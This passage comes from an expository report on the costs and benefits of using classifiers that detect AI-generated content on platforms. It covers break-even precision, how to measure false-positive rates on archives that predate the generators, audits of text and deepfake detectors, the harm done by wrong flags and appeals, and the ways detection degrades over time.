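| Measure prevalence | The error in the estimate exceeds the change the platform needs to see | Stop unless the platform knows f to within about 0.05 points |

For the first three jobs, the platform should subtract running costs before deciding, and it should check the milder jobs before switching the model off.

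The formula r/B leaves out some complications of review. At a minute each, 139,500 flags would take 2,325 hours a day, or about 290 eight-hour shifts. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they confirm 90% of the real targets and wrongly confirm 5% of the other flagged items, they act on 36,000 targets and 4,975 genuine posts, a precision of 88%. That easily passes the test for removal, but the most a review can cost and still be worthwhile falls from 29% of B to 22%. Reviewing flags also takes time from other work. If 40% of the posts that users report turn out to be targets, and there are enough reports to fill the day, reviewers should read reports instead.

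B grows with a post's audience, so a review can be worthwhile for a post expected to get a million views even when the classifier's precision is far too low to justify reviewing a post expected to get 500.

When a platform uses a classifier for measurement, the main risk is a wrong value for the false-positive rate f. If the true f is 1% and the platform believes it is 0.5%, the correction formula gives a base rate of 1.1% when the real one is 0.5%. The same half-point mistake would shift an estimate of 24% by only about half a point. A classifier is therefore much better at tracking something common, like AI text on the web, than something rare, like election deepfakes. Visokay and colleagues measured false-positive rates on 30 collections of web pages that predate capable models, so nearly every flag was an error. A platform could use its own old uploads in the same way, though photographs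 from 2019 came from different phones, and the classifier may make different errors on them.

Precision is an estimate. If reviewers check 400 randomly chosen flags and find 29% correct, the true figure is probably between 24% and 33%, which is above the label's 20% break-even point. When the range includes the break-even point, the platform has to decide without being sure. Vickers and colleagues argue that the option with the better expected result is still the right one, just as someone with records of two bus routes home would take the one that has been faster on average, even if the difference were not statistically significant. But unlike switching bus routes, dismantling and rebuilding a moderation system costs money, so checking another thousand flags may be cheaper than acting on a narrow result.

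### Three objections

Skeptics may say that the rule depends on numbers nobody has. No platform knows how much a wrong label harms an illustrator, or how to compare that with the harm from a fake post about a tornado.

Doctors have the same problem when they judge a test that predicts cancer, because they need to know how many unnecessary biopsies are worth one early diagnosis. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) uses the risk at which a patient would accept treatment to work out how that patient weighs the two mistakes. A doctor who would do a biopsy at a 10% risk is treating a missed cancer as at least nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In the same way, a platform that labels posts at 29% precision is acting as if a wrong label does at most about 40% of the harm a correct one averts, even if it has never estimated C and B.

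Vickers and Elkin then calculated the value of a test across the range of plausible weights. Their measure, net benefit, is the formula at the start of this section with k left out and the rest divided by B. The table gives net benefit across these weights for three versions of the classifier, in units of B per day. A value of 15,125 means that the classifier does as much good as one that found 15,125 targets a day and never made a mistake.

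| Harm of a wrong flag (C) | Precision needed | t = 80%, f = 1%, alone | t = 50%, f = 0.1%, alone | f = 1%, after provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/10 | 9% | 30,050 | 24,005 | 2,550 |
| B/4 | 20% | 15,125 | 22,513 | −12,375 |
| B/2 | 33% | −9,750 | 20,025 | −37,250 |
| B | 50% | −59,500 | 15,050 | −87,000 |

The classifier with the higher threshold is worth using in every row, so people who disagree about C can still agree to keep it. The one running behind provenance is worth using only if a wrong flag is nearly harmless. The disagreement about C matters much only for the first version, which is worth using if C is below about 40% of B. Surveys of wrongly labelled creators could help to establish whether it is.

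A team that wants to keep its classifier can abuse this method by picking whatever range of weights suits it. Vickers and colleagues warn that researchers sometimes recommend a model at exactly the thresholds where it scores well, and they say the range should be chosen first. Their prostate example stops at a 20% risk because they consider it unreasonable to demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* also sets its main range in advance, at 5% to 30%. A missed cancer therefore counts 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral at the low end of the range and about 2.3 times as much at the high end.

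The second objection is moral. The label passes in the first example even though it wrongly marks 99,500 posts a day, and if B is large enough the formula gives a positive total for any number of wrong flags. The people who bear those errors get nothing in return. For some of them the harm is greater, because others take the flag as an accusation of deception. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, separates the steps in such an accusation: the text resembles machine writing, so it came from a machine, so this person used one, so this person broke a rule. Each step needs its own evidence, and a classifier can help with the first two at most.

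This objection seems right about removal and account penalties, and no adjustment of C fully answers it. A better answer is a limit on false accusations that holds however large the classifier's benefits are. Chicago Booth Review's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use* describes Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas's "policy cap", under which an institution sets its highest acceptable rate of false accusations before it looks at how much the detector misses. A classifier would have to stay within the cap and also pass the break-even test, because the cap does not account for the base rate. The objection has less force where a wrong flag only sends a post to a reviewer, and almost none where the platform uses the scores to measure trends. It also applies to fakes the classifier misses, since the person shown in a sexual deepfake has rights too.

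The last objection is that the formula gives no credit for deterrence. A visible detector may persuade some people not to upload targets, and those uploads never appear in t or π. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2005), in *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture*, modeled hackers who weigh the rewards of an intrusion against the risk of being caught. In their model, a detector has positive value only if its detection rate is above a critical level, and below that level it encourages hackers. The positive value comes from deterrence, not from the extra intrusions the detector finds.

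The classifier running behind provenance loses 12,375B a day while 25,000 unmarked targets arrive. To make up that loss, it would have to deter another 12,375 targets a day, so switching it off would have to raise the number of unmarked targets by about half. An increase that large would be hard to miss if a platform switched the classifier off in a few randomly chosen regions for a month and counted targets in a random sample of uploads.

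There are reasons to expect less deterrence on a platform. The hackers in the model face a penalty at least as large as their reward, whereas a spammer whose clip gets a label loses very little and can open another account. A visible detector lets uploaders test their clips until one gets through. It may also deter honest people, such as photographers who stop posting because their work is repeatedly mislabeled, and that harm should be counted in C.

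## Measuring and pricing false positives

In the example of ten million uploads a day, whether automatic removal was worthwhile depended mostly on the false-positive rate, f. The rate on a vendor's website was measured on the vendor's test set and may not hold for a platform's posts, which are usually shorter, messier and in more languages.

### Testing on posts older than the generators

To measure f, a platform needs items that it knows are genuine, and it can't get them by asking people to pick them out. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), admissions staff at an American public policy program rated essays for signs of AI. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the staff rated the AI essay as more suspicious only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

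The platform's own archive is a better source for measuring false positives, since any flag on a comment from 2018 must be an error. The platform runs a random sample of such posts through the detector at the threshold it uses for new uploads, and the share flagged is the false positive rate. It should compress old images the way it compresses new ones, since compression can change a detector's score.

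The cutoff date depends on the medium. For text, researchers have used dates between 2019, when OpenAI released its early language model GPT-2, and the end of 2021. Visokay and colleagues, who chose the later date, checked that their old web pages were free of AI text by running Pangram 4, a commercial detector, on 20,100 of them. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that a weaker, openly available Pangram model had flagged. If those 1,593 had contained early machine text, the stronger detector should have caught many of them. Profile pictures need an earlier cutoff, because anyone could download a generated face by 2019.

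A false-positive rate measured on old posts can still be wrong. Developers often train detectors on old writing because they can be sure it is human, and a detector may do better on posts it was trained on than on new ones, which makes the measured rate too low. Other detectors measure how predictable a passage is to a language model, and for these the measured rate is too high. The computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch explains in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) that text from a model's own training data is unusually predictable to it. That may be why one detector labeled a passage from Janelle Shane's 2019 book about AI as machine-written with 98.7% confidence.

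An old archive also can't show how a detector performs on the way people write now. A platform can pay people to write new samples under supervision, but this is slow. One collection that Visokay and colleagues used has 353 texts from recruited authors, only 95 of them written without AI.

### Two audits of old text

*A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems* (Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues, 2026) tested five research detectors on comments from 2019. The comments were longer than 50 tokens (words or parts of words) and came from three Reddit communities and the YouTube channels of CNN, MSNBC and Fox News. A separate set contained YouTube comments about LGBTQ+ people. The table gives the share of 2019 comments that each detector flagged, and nearly all of these flags must be errors.

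| Detector | r/Democrat | r/Republicans | r/BlackPeopleTwitter | News comments on YouTube | YouTube comments about LGBTQ+ people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIDAR | 18% | 11% | 9% | 14–17% | 19–21% |
| Ghostbusters | 13% | 18% | 13% | 17–21% | 27–30% |
| Binoculars | 15% | 15% | 21% | Not reported | 24–25% |
| RADAR | 62% | 40% | 73% | 66–69% | 69–70% |

The fifth detector, which measures a geometric property of text, appears only in combination with RAIDAR, and the pair flagged 13% to 16% of the news comments.

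RAIDAR asks a language model to rewrite a text and counts the edits, on the theory that models change machine writing less than human writing. Dutta and colleagues set it to flag 1% of the human text in its original test data, but on social media it flagged 9 to 21 times that share. RADAR, a different detector, flagged 73% of comments in r/BlackPeopleTwitter in 2019 and 70% in 2024, so it was mostly detecting something other than AI writing.

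Dutta and colleagues also tried to reduce RAIDAR's errors by retraining it on the old comments it had flagged most confidently, relabelled as human. Its error rate fell from 15% to 9% on Fox News comments and from 17% to 15% on MSNBC comments. Any platform that tries this should keep some old posts out of the retraining so that it can still measure the error rate.

Visokay and colleagues found a similar gap on the web. They set their detectors' thresholds to flag 1% of human text in standard benchmarks, but the open Pangram model wrongly flagged 4.5% of old English-only pages and 28.5% of old pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered many of them.

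Requiring two detectors to agree removes most false positives if their mistakes are unrelated, as they are for Binoculars and the open Pangram model. Both flagged only 5,278 of 1.77 million old English-language pages, or 0.3%. Requiring agreement also misses more AI text. In a benchmark where each model alone caught 72% of the AI texts, only about 58% were caught by both. But if 0.5% of pages were targets, about 49% of the pages flagged by both models would be targets, compared with 11% for Binoculars alone.

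### What the best text detectors achieve

The worst detectors in these audits are free research tools, and paid ones do much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in six genres ranging from Amazon reviews to novels, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. Pangram wrongly flagged at most 0.75% of the human passages in any genre. GPTZero and OriginalityAI, two other commercial tools, stayed below 2.5%. RoBERTa, an open-source model trained on GPT-2's output, flagged between 31% and 78%.

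Those figures use thresholds that Jabarian and Imas tuned separately for each genre, on the same passages they scored. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.000 for novels, and a platform can't reset the threshold for every post. With a single threshold of 0.5, though, Pangram did even better on human writing, flagging none of the 1,992 human passages, and it missed 1% to 3% of the AI ones.

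Newer tests also found few false positives. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 English documents that they trusted to be human, and it flagged none. It caught 97% of their fully AI-generated documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model, did as well with a simple prompt and made one error. In the Isley and colleagues study, Pangram labelled as AI-written at most 0.1% of the essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT could have helped them. The result on old web pages, two errors in 20,100, may be the most convincing for a platform because those pages were a random sample of the web rather than a tidy benchmark.

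At these error rates, with f at 0.01% and t at 97%, a detector screening ten million uploads with 50,000 targets would make 48,500 correct flags and 995 wrong ones, a precision of 98%. AI text detectors now work, at least for long passages of English prose, despite the common claim that they don't. A platform could reasonably automate enforcement of a rule that depends only on whether AI wrote a long text.

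Most posts, however, are not long passages of English prose. The documents in Desai and colleagues' collection average 751 words. Jabarian and Imas tested 160 passages under 50 words, and Pangram's error rate on the short Amazon and restaurant reviews was around 2%. Desai and colleagues also excluded non-English text and web text of doubtful origin from their error rates. One of them works for Pangram.

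The false positive rate also depends on what counts as a flag and what counts as an error. If Pangram's middle category for partly AI text counts as a flag, its error rate on the old admissions essays rises to between 1.4% and 2.8%. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that detectors flagged none of a set of research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but after an AI model lightly edited the same abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Those flags are errors if the platform bans machine-written posts but allows grammar checks, and testing on an archive of old posts won't reveal them.

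Cost is another obstacle. Desai and colleagues put Pangram's standard price at five cents per 100 words, so checking ten million 50-word posts would cost $250,000 a day. A platform could instead run a free detector on every post and pay Pangram to check only the posts it flags. Checking the 139,500 flagged posts in the earlier example would cost about $3,500 a day.

None of these results covers images, audio or video. Singh and colleagues compared two image detectors, and the better one wrongly flagged seven in 1,000 real faces, many times Pangram's false positive rate on long text.

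### Policy caps

Detectors with different thresholds are hard to compare, because one may have fewer false positives only by missing more AI content. Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold to stay under the same policy cap, the highest false positive rate an institution will accept, and then compare how much AI content each one misses. In their data, caps of 0.5% to 1% barely affected Pangram. GPTZero and OriginalityAI missed far more than Pangram under the strictest cap, 0.01%, but did much better at 1%.

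Rearranging the break-even test gives the highest f at which an action pays:

f_max = (B/C) · [π/(1 − π)] · t

If targets make up 0.5% of uploads and the detection rate t is 80%, the false positive rate f must stay below 0.4% for a removal that does as much harm when wrong as good when right. For a label with the same benefit and a quarter of the harm, the limit is 1.6%. If the platform has also promised its users that f won't exceed 1%, that cap replaces the 1.6% limit for labels, while removals must still stay below 0.4%.

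Jabarian and Imas used 1,992 passages, so a single error gives a false positive rate of 0.05%. That sample was too small to check whether any detector met a cap of 0.01%. They could only check whether it made no errors in the sample.

### How many genuine items a test needs

If a detector's true false-positive rate is f, the chance that it flags none of n genuine items is (1 − f)^n, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/f. So if a detector flags none of n genuine items, the platform can be 95% confident only that f is below about 3/n.

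A perfect score on 495 passages therefore shows only that f is below about 0.6%, which would allow nearly 60,000 wrong flags a day in the example. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), which checks how often AI search engines cite AI-written pages, reports a "zero false positive rate" for Pangram and GPTZero from 200 human texts. A test that small can't rule out a rate of 1.5%. The table applies the same reasoning to Pangram's other results.

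| Test of Pangram | Genuine items | Wrong flags | f is probably below |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold 0.5 | 1,992 | 0 | 0.15% |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 | 0 | 0.03% |
| Visokay and colleagues | 20,100 | 2 | 0.03% |

To show that f is below one in 10,000, a platform needs to test the detector on about 30,000 genuine items with no errors, or about 47,000 with one error. The detector has to be much better than the cap to have a good chance of passing. A detector that errs on one item in 10,000 would make three errors on average in 30,000 items. One that errs on one in 100,000 would get through the 30,000 items without an error about three times in four.

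This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, and the web pages show that they may not be. If a detector misclassifies pages because of one site's template, a thousand flags from that site are one mistake repeated. Sampling one post per account avoids most of the problem. A platform also needs enough posts in each group it cares about. Showing that f is below 0.1% in each of 20 languages takes 3,000 clean posts per language, or 60,000 in all. Large platforms have archives that size, but a new one may have no posts from before 2022.

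### What a wrong flag costs

The harm from a wrong flag, C, falls partly on the person who made the item. Most of the documented cases involve writers, and none began with a platform's classifier. They show how much harm an accusation can do, but not how much a typical wrong label does.

NPR reports that Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter who has written nonfiction for more than 20 years, sent a prospective client a writing sample that several detectors flagged, though she had written it without AI. The client hired someone else, though she told NPR that experience and fit decided the matter. *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (Illingworth, 2026) describes the crime novelist Jerry Falade, who had a two-book offer reportedly worth more than $2 million when readers of the manuscript began to say it looked like AI. Within days, his agents withdrew the book because they could no longer establish how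 it had been written. Falade denies using AI. The suspicion came from people, so a better detector might have helped him.

An accusation can also remain unresolved for a long time. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after giving the award, because a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the prize had reached no conclusion when Visokay and colleagues wrote about the case.

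Musicians face a more direct loss because some platforms ban AI music altogether. Boisvert (2026), in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians*, relays reports from Digital Music News that several detectors flag human-made songs, most often electronic music, including tracks from the 1980s. A wrongly flagged artist could lose their place on a streaming service and the income from it. Neither article counts how often this has happened.

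Detectors also harm some people they have not flagged recently. McGraw, for example, now avoids em dashes and leaves out commas, hoping the inconsistency will look human.

Rare, severe losses can account for most of the average harm from false positives. Suppose one wrong flag in 10,000 costs somebody $50,000 and the rest cost nothing. The average harm is only $5, but a platform with 99,500 wrong flags a day would cause about ten of these losses daily. A survey of a few hundred wrongly flagged users would probably miss all of them, so the platform should also look for serious cases in complaints and press reports.

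The rest of C is the harm to viewers who disbelieve something true. Clark and Lewandowsky's deepfake experiments allow a rough estimate. Their warning cut the share of viewers who relied on a fake confession by 39 percentage points, and the share who relied on a real one by 24. If disbelieving a true video is as bad as believing a false one, a wrong warning does about 60% as much harm as a correct one prevents, before counting any harm to the person who posted the video. A label then needs 38% precision to break even, up from 20% in the earlier example, so a label with 29% precision does more harm than good.

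The 60% is uncertain because the experiments were small and their warning was blunter than a platform's label. It would hold for a milder label if the wording weakened both effects equally. Disbelieving a real video of, say, a police beating could be much worse than believing an average fake, because the video may be the victim's only evidence.

### Who bears the errors

An average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose one user in ten writes in a style that a detector wrongly flags 5% of the time, and it wrongly flags everyone else 0.5% of the time. The average is 0.95%, which meets a 1% cap even though the detector wrongly flags that tenth ten times as often. A platform should therefore apply its cap to each large group as well as to all users together.

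Language produces the widest gaps. In the web study, the rate for bilingual pages was six times that for English-only pages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that a popular free detector flagged 81.4% of human-written passages in Kazakh. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random AI text above a random human one, was 0.29, so reversing its verdicts would have worked better. Once the researchers had set thresholds on Kazakh human text, other detectors wrongly flagged only 0.6% to 1.4% of human passages, but they missed much of the machine text. Calibrating for each language can lower f, but the detector may then catch too little to be worth running in that language.

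Evidence is mixed on whether detectors wrongly flag some groups of English writers more often than others. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. When they cut every post to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. This is weak evidence about current tools because the detector is obsolete and some of the posts were recent enough to contain real AI text. Chambers and Kelley also cite a well-known finding that detectors flag non-native English writers more often. Isley and colleagues looked for that pattern among applicants to the policy program and found no extra errors for international students or those who had taken an English test. Better detectors may have reduced the problem, at least for long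 essays by strong students.

In Dutta and colleagues' audit, the group flagged most depended on the detector. RADAR and Binoculars flagged r/BlackPeopleTwitter more than the other Reddit communities, while RAIDAR and Ghostbusters flagged it least, though for Ghostbusters the difference from r/Democrat was within the margin of error. Dutta and colleagues conclude that detectors flag liberal discussion slightly more than conservative discussion, but that looks doubtful because Ghostbusters did the opposite on Reddit. The results were more consistent for comments about LGBTQ+ people, which all three detectors with a comparable figure flagged more often than general news comments, though there were only 1,651 such comments across two years. Since the direction of a bias can change with the detector, a platform can't rely on another audit's list of affected groups. It has to measure false positives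 in its own archive by language, community and genre, and do so again whenever it changes detectors.

Frequent posters are also more likely to be wrongly flagged. At a false positive rate of 1%, someone who posts 100 genuine items a year has a 63% chance of at least one wrong flag if the errors are independent. The admissions data show the same effect on a small scale. In the 2022 cycle, Pangram marked 2.8% of essays as wholly or partly AI, but 11.9% of applicants had at least one such essay, because each applicant submitted five.

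### What appeals repair

Appeals lower C, but by less than platforms might hope. If a share a of wrongly flagged people appeal, a share g of those appeals succeed, and a successful appeal saves a share s of the harm, then

C after appeals = C · (1 − a · g · s)

Suppose 30% of wrongly labeled users appeal, 80% of those appeals succeed, and each success comes in time to prevent half the harm. The average harm per false positive, C, then falls by 12%. This lowers the label's break-even precision from 20% to 18%, which would rarely change a decision.

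A platform can raise s by acting more slowly, for example by notifying the uploader a day before a label appears. It can raise a and g by making appeals effortless. YouTube, for example, lets creators remove many automatic labels themselves. But people who post real targets will also use this option. If 30% of honest creators remove a wrong label at once, and 60% of deceptive ones remove a correct label, C falls by 30% but B falls by 60%. The label then needs a precision of 30% to break even, so in this case the easy appeal makes the classifier harder to justify.

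A stricter appeal needs evidence, and honest people often have none. The Reuters Institute lists what an editor can check when a reporter is under suspicion, such as whether the reporter's style has changed, how they describe their writing process, and whether they can show a document history. It concludes that certainty will be impossible in most cases. A platform's reviewer has much less information than an editor. If the reviewer only looks at the detector's score again, the appeal will repeat the error.

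Cautious wording helps in cases that nobody can settle. ProudlyHuman, which certifies work as human-made, tells applicants who fail that it could not confirm a human wrote the work. Neil Clarke, editor of the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, follows a similar rule for manuscripts. "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation," he told NPR.

Many wrong flags are never appealed. McGraw decided not to press the matter because the job was minor, and quiet demotions often go unappealed too. When a platform removes a wrong label from real footage, viewers who saw the label usually won't come back to see the change. A platform can estimate how many errors go uncorrected by comparing its appeals with its archive test. If f is 1% in the archive test, the platform should expect about 99,500 wrong flags a day. If 3,000 people a day win their appeals, about 97% of the errors remain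 uncorrected.

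## Measuring how fast detection degrades

A platform can use old posts to measure how often a classifier flags genuine items, but not t, the share of targets it still catches, because old posts contain no recent fakes. This share usually falls after launch because people move to generators the classifier wasn't trained on, posts lose detail as users crop, compress and re-upload them, and some uploaders try to fool the classifier. A platform needs to know which of these is happening because new training examples can help with new generators and degraded copies, but may help only briefly against uploaders who keep changing tactics.

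### Telling the causes apart

A platform can trace most of the decline to its causes by keeping three collections of fakes and running the classifier on them every month. The launch collection holds fakes from generators that were popular when engineers trained the classifier. The current collection holds fakes made from the same prompts with this month's popular generators. The reposted collection holds copies of the current fakes that have passed through the platform's upload software, then been saved and posted again. If the classifier catches 80% of the launch collection, 65% of the current one and 40% of the reposted one, new generators account for 15 points of the loss, and uploading and reposting account for 25.

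Evasion is harder to measure because the platform sees only the attempts it catches. To find the rest, people have to label a random sample of live uploads. If the sample contains 200 targets, an estimate of 80% for t has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. When 0.5% of uploads are targets, finding 200 takes about 40,000 uploads, or 670 hours of review at a minute each. Weighting the sample toward high-scoring uploads, as Dobi and colleagues do, reduces the work, but the targets the classifier misses have low scores, so the sample still needs many low-scoring uploads.

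### New generators

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the usual baseline for images, video and audio. It tested open-source detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024, on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. On average, AUC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than in the detectors' own papers. One video detector fell from 0.96 to 0.63, and an audio detector fell from 1.00 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

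Commercial tools did better. In December 2024, the best ones correctly classified 78% of the videos, 82% of the images and 89% of the audio. The audio figure probably overstates their accuracy, because the team had consulted commercial detectors when labelling some of the recordings.

New generators caused only part of the drop. People submitted items they had doubts about, so both the fakes and the genuine items were harder to classify than a platform's ordinary traffic. Comparing types of video comes closer to isolating the effect of new generators. Two detectors were 21% less accurate on clips that seemed to come from diffusion models, the newer kind of generator behind tools such as OpenAI's Sora, than on other videos. Further training on part of the collection shrank the gap to about 5%.

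*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test, using the kind of video that worries platforms most. Liang, Ma and colleagues took the first frame of each of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises and gave it, with a written description, to nine video generators. The generators produced 16,056 fakes, each beginning with a real scene and continuing with invented events. The team tested 19 detectors, including seven traditional ones built to find traces of generation or editing.

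Those seven detectors scored AUCs of 0.68 to 0.99 on earlier public benchmarks. On the crisis clips, they averaged 0.44 to 0.57, depending on the generator. At a threshold that flags 5% of genuine clips, they caught 2.8% to 7.5% of the fakes on average, about as well as flagging clips at random. Past results were also a poor guide to which detector to buy, because detectors' rankings on the public benchmark barely matched their rankings on the crisis clips (a correlation of 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match).

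In 26 of the 63 pairings of a traditional detector with a generator, the AUC was below 0.5, meaning the detector was more likely to score real crisis footage higher than fake footage. A platform that labelled the highest-scoring clips as fake in those cases would mostly discredit real footage.

Two detectors seemed to be exceptions. Both were versions of Skyra, a language model that can view images and has had extra training in spotting AI video, and they averaged 69% to 70% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. But their success depended on the timestamps Skyra receives with the frames. One version detected 96% of one generator's clips when they all lasted about five seconds, compared with 34% when the lengths varied. Replacing the timestamps with frame numbers, while leaving the pictures unchanged, cut average accuracy to about 55%. Skyra probably learned to rely on clip length from a dataset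 its developers had released, in which fakes were more likely than real clips to end at exactly five seconds. A detector like this can fail as soon as a popular generator changes its default clip length.

General-purpose models did not solve the problem either. The best of the ten, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 63%, ranging from 54% on clips from one commercial generator to 75% on clips from an open-source one.

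People also made many errors. Twenty reviewers recognized 60% of the generated clips and wrongly called 23% of the real ones generated. In the earlier example of ten million daily uploads, human review of flagged clips raised precision to 88%, but with Liang and colleagues' error rates it would reach only about 52%. Professional moderators should do better because they can look up where a clip came from, while the people in the study had only the clip to judge.

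*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial detection services, which Liang and colleagues did not. It used 232 images and 173 videos from the Political Deepfakes Incident Database, a collection of political fakes and suspected fakes that circulated on social media. For some of the tools tested, the table gives AUC and the share of fakes missed at the default threshold.

| Detector | Images, AUC | Images, fakes missed | Videos, AUC | Videos, fakes missed |
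|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRM (academic) | 0.75 | 19% | 0.70 | 4% |
| KitwareDetector (US government program) | 0.57 | 99% | 0.54 | 100% |
| Reality Defender (paid) | 0.96 | 6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| AI or Not (paid) | 0.95 | 12% | 0.59 | 17% |
| Hive Moderation (paid) | 0.94 | 19% | 0.78 | 66% |
| GPT-5 (paid, general-purpose) | 0.97 | 18% | 0.85 | 37% |

On images, the best paid tools far outperformed the academic ones, none of which had an AUC above 0.75, but one paid tool scored only 0.39. On video, the three paid detection services did not clearly outperform the academic detectors. SRM missed few fake videos, but its overall accuracy implies that it also flagged most of the genuine ones.

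Because most of the collection is fake, a model that called every image fake would have been right 86% of the time, and only four of the nine commercial image tools did better. The collection also has at most about 30 genuine images and 30 genuine videos, far too few to measure a false-positive rate. Its fakes include memes and Photoshop edits, which a tool built to detect AI might reasonably leave unflagged. A general-purpose model may also recognize a famous fake from news coverage, which wouldn't help it detect a new one.

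### Ordinary handling

Files usually reach a platform after somebody has compressed, resized or captioned them. To imitate this, Liang and colleagues re-encoded 150 of their real clips and the matching fakes, halved their resolution, lowered their frame rate and added a news-style badge. Five setups of detectors specially trained on AI video caught an average of 46% of the fakes in the original files. Re-encoding alone cut that to 30%, and all four changes together cut it to 1.4%.

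The detectors classified almost everything as real. Adding the badge after re-encoding reduced detection from 30% to 14%, although it left the scene unchanged.

Short videos often have background music and overlaid text, which cause similar problems for detectors. In Chandra and colleagues' tests, audio detectors were 18% less accurate on recordings with background music, even after further training, and missed many more of the fakes. Image detectors were 9% less accurate on pictures with overlaid text.

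Lin and colleagues found much smaller effects when they compressed, blurred, rotated or recolored their political images and videos. For most detectors, AUC changed by less than 10%, probably because the files came from social media and had already lost most of the detail that such processing destroys. A platform should therefore test its classifier on files that have already circulated, since it will look more accurate on clean files than it will be in use. The platform can also run the classifier on each file at upload, before compressing it, though that won't undo damage from earlier reposts.

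### Why AUC hides threshold failure

AUC measures only how well a detector ranks fakes above genuine items. If an update lowered every score by 0.3, the ranking would stay the same and so would the AUC. But the tornado clip that scored 0.93 would score 0.63, and a platform with a threshold of 0.9 would stop flagging it.

A detector can have a better-than-chance AUC and still miss most fakes. When Liang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to rate clips on a scale, it ranked fakes above real clips somewhat better than chance, with an AUC of 0.62. When it had to give a verdict, it called more than 99% of the real clips real but caught only 3% to 4% of the fakes. Hive Moderation had the highest video AUC of the three paid services in the political test and still missed two-thirds of the fakes.

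AUC also averages over thresholds that no platform would use, including ones that flag half of all genuine posts. One traditional detector, ReStraV, had an AUC of 0.67 on clips from the generator Kling but caught none of them at a threshold that flags 5% of real clips. *VendorBench-100* (2026), a comparison of deepfake image detectors, ranks them by a threshold-dependent measure and uses AUC only to break ties, because the two measures give conflicting results for some models.

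The best evidence on thresholds comes from audio. Researchers often report a detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. Finding that threshold requires knowing which recordings are fake, which a platform doesn't know in advance. Schäfer and Steinebach (2026), in *Reality Check*, therefore compared that threshold with ones fixed beforehand.

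Five detectors were scored on In-the-Wild, a set of real and faked celebrity recordings from social media, using F1, a measure that falls when a detector misses fakes or raises false alarms. The best detector's score depended on how the threshold was chosen. It reached 91% with the threshold chosen in hindsight, but 65% with the threshold fixed at a probability of 50%. Carrying over the equal-error threshold from another dataset gave 78%, and carrying over the threshold that had maximized F1 on that dataset gave 88%.

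The same detectors did much worse on SocialDF, a newer set of about 1,470 recordings, nearly all from Instagram. No threshold worked well. The best F1 with a threshold fixed in advance was 53%, and when the detectors processed whole recordings at the 50% threshold, they classified every one as genuine.

On In-the-Wild, the best detector still ranked recordings well, so a platform could fix the problem by labelling only a few hundred recent recordings and moving the threshold. On SocialDF, the ranking itself had failed, so the platform would need to retrain or replace the detector. A platform can tell which repair it needs by checking both AUC and t at the current threshold.

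### Deliberate evasion

Text detectors are much better than video detectors at catching output from new generators. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on passages of about 500 words written by three leading models. When the model had only a short prompt, such as a request for a story about a lost dog, each detector missed zero to two of the 297 passages.

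The researchers also showed each model five passages by a particular author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of the resulting passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, and the detectors missed 24% to 29% of it. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the sample is small, so that rate is only rough.

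These miss rates include passages that a detector called partly AI. Counting those as caught lowers Pangram's rate to 6% and GPTZero's to 9%. Epoch AI tested only this technique, and combining several would probably raise the rates. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) found that having a second model rewrite AI text could defeat a range of the detectors available then.

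A 10% miss rate barely changes the break-even point. At a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, roughly what Pangram achieves on long English text, the label in the earlier example is worth applying as long as t is above 0.5%. The bigger problem is that people who bother to evade detection are more likely to be running a scam or a propaganda campaign than posting harmless filler, so the missed 10% may account for much more than 10% of the harm. A platform can check this by weighting each missed item by its views and the harm it did.

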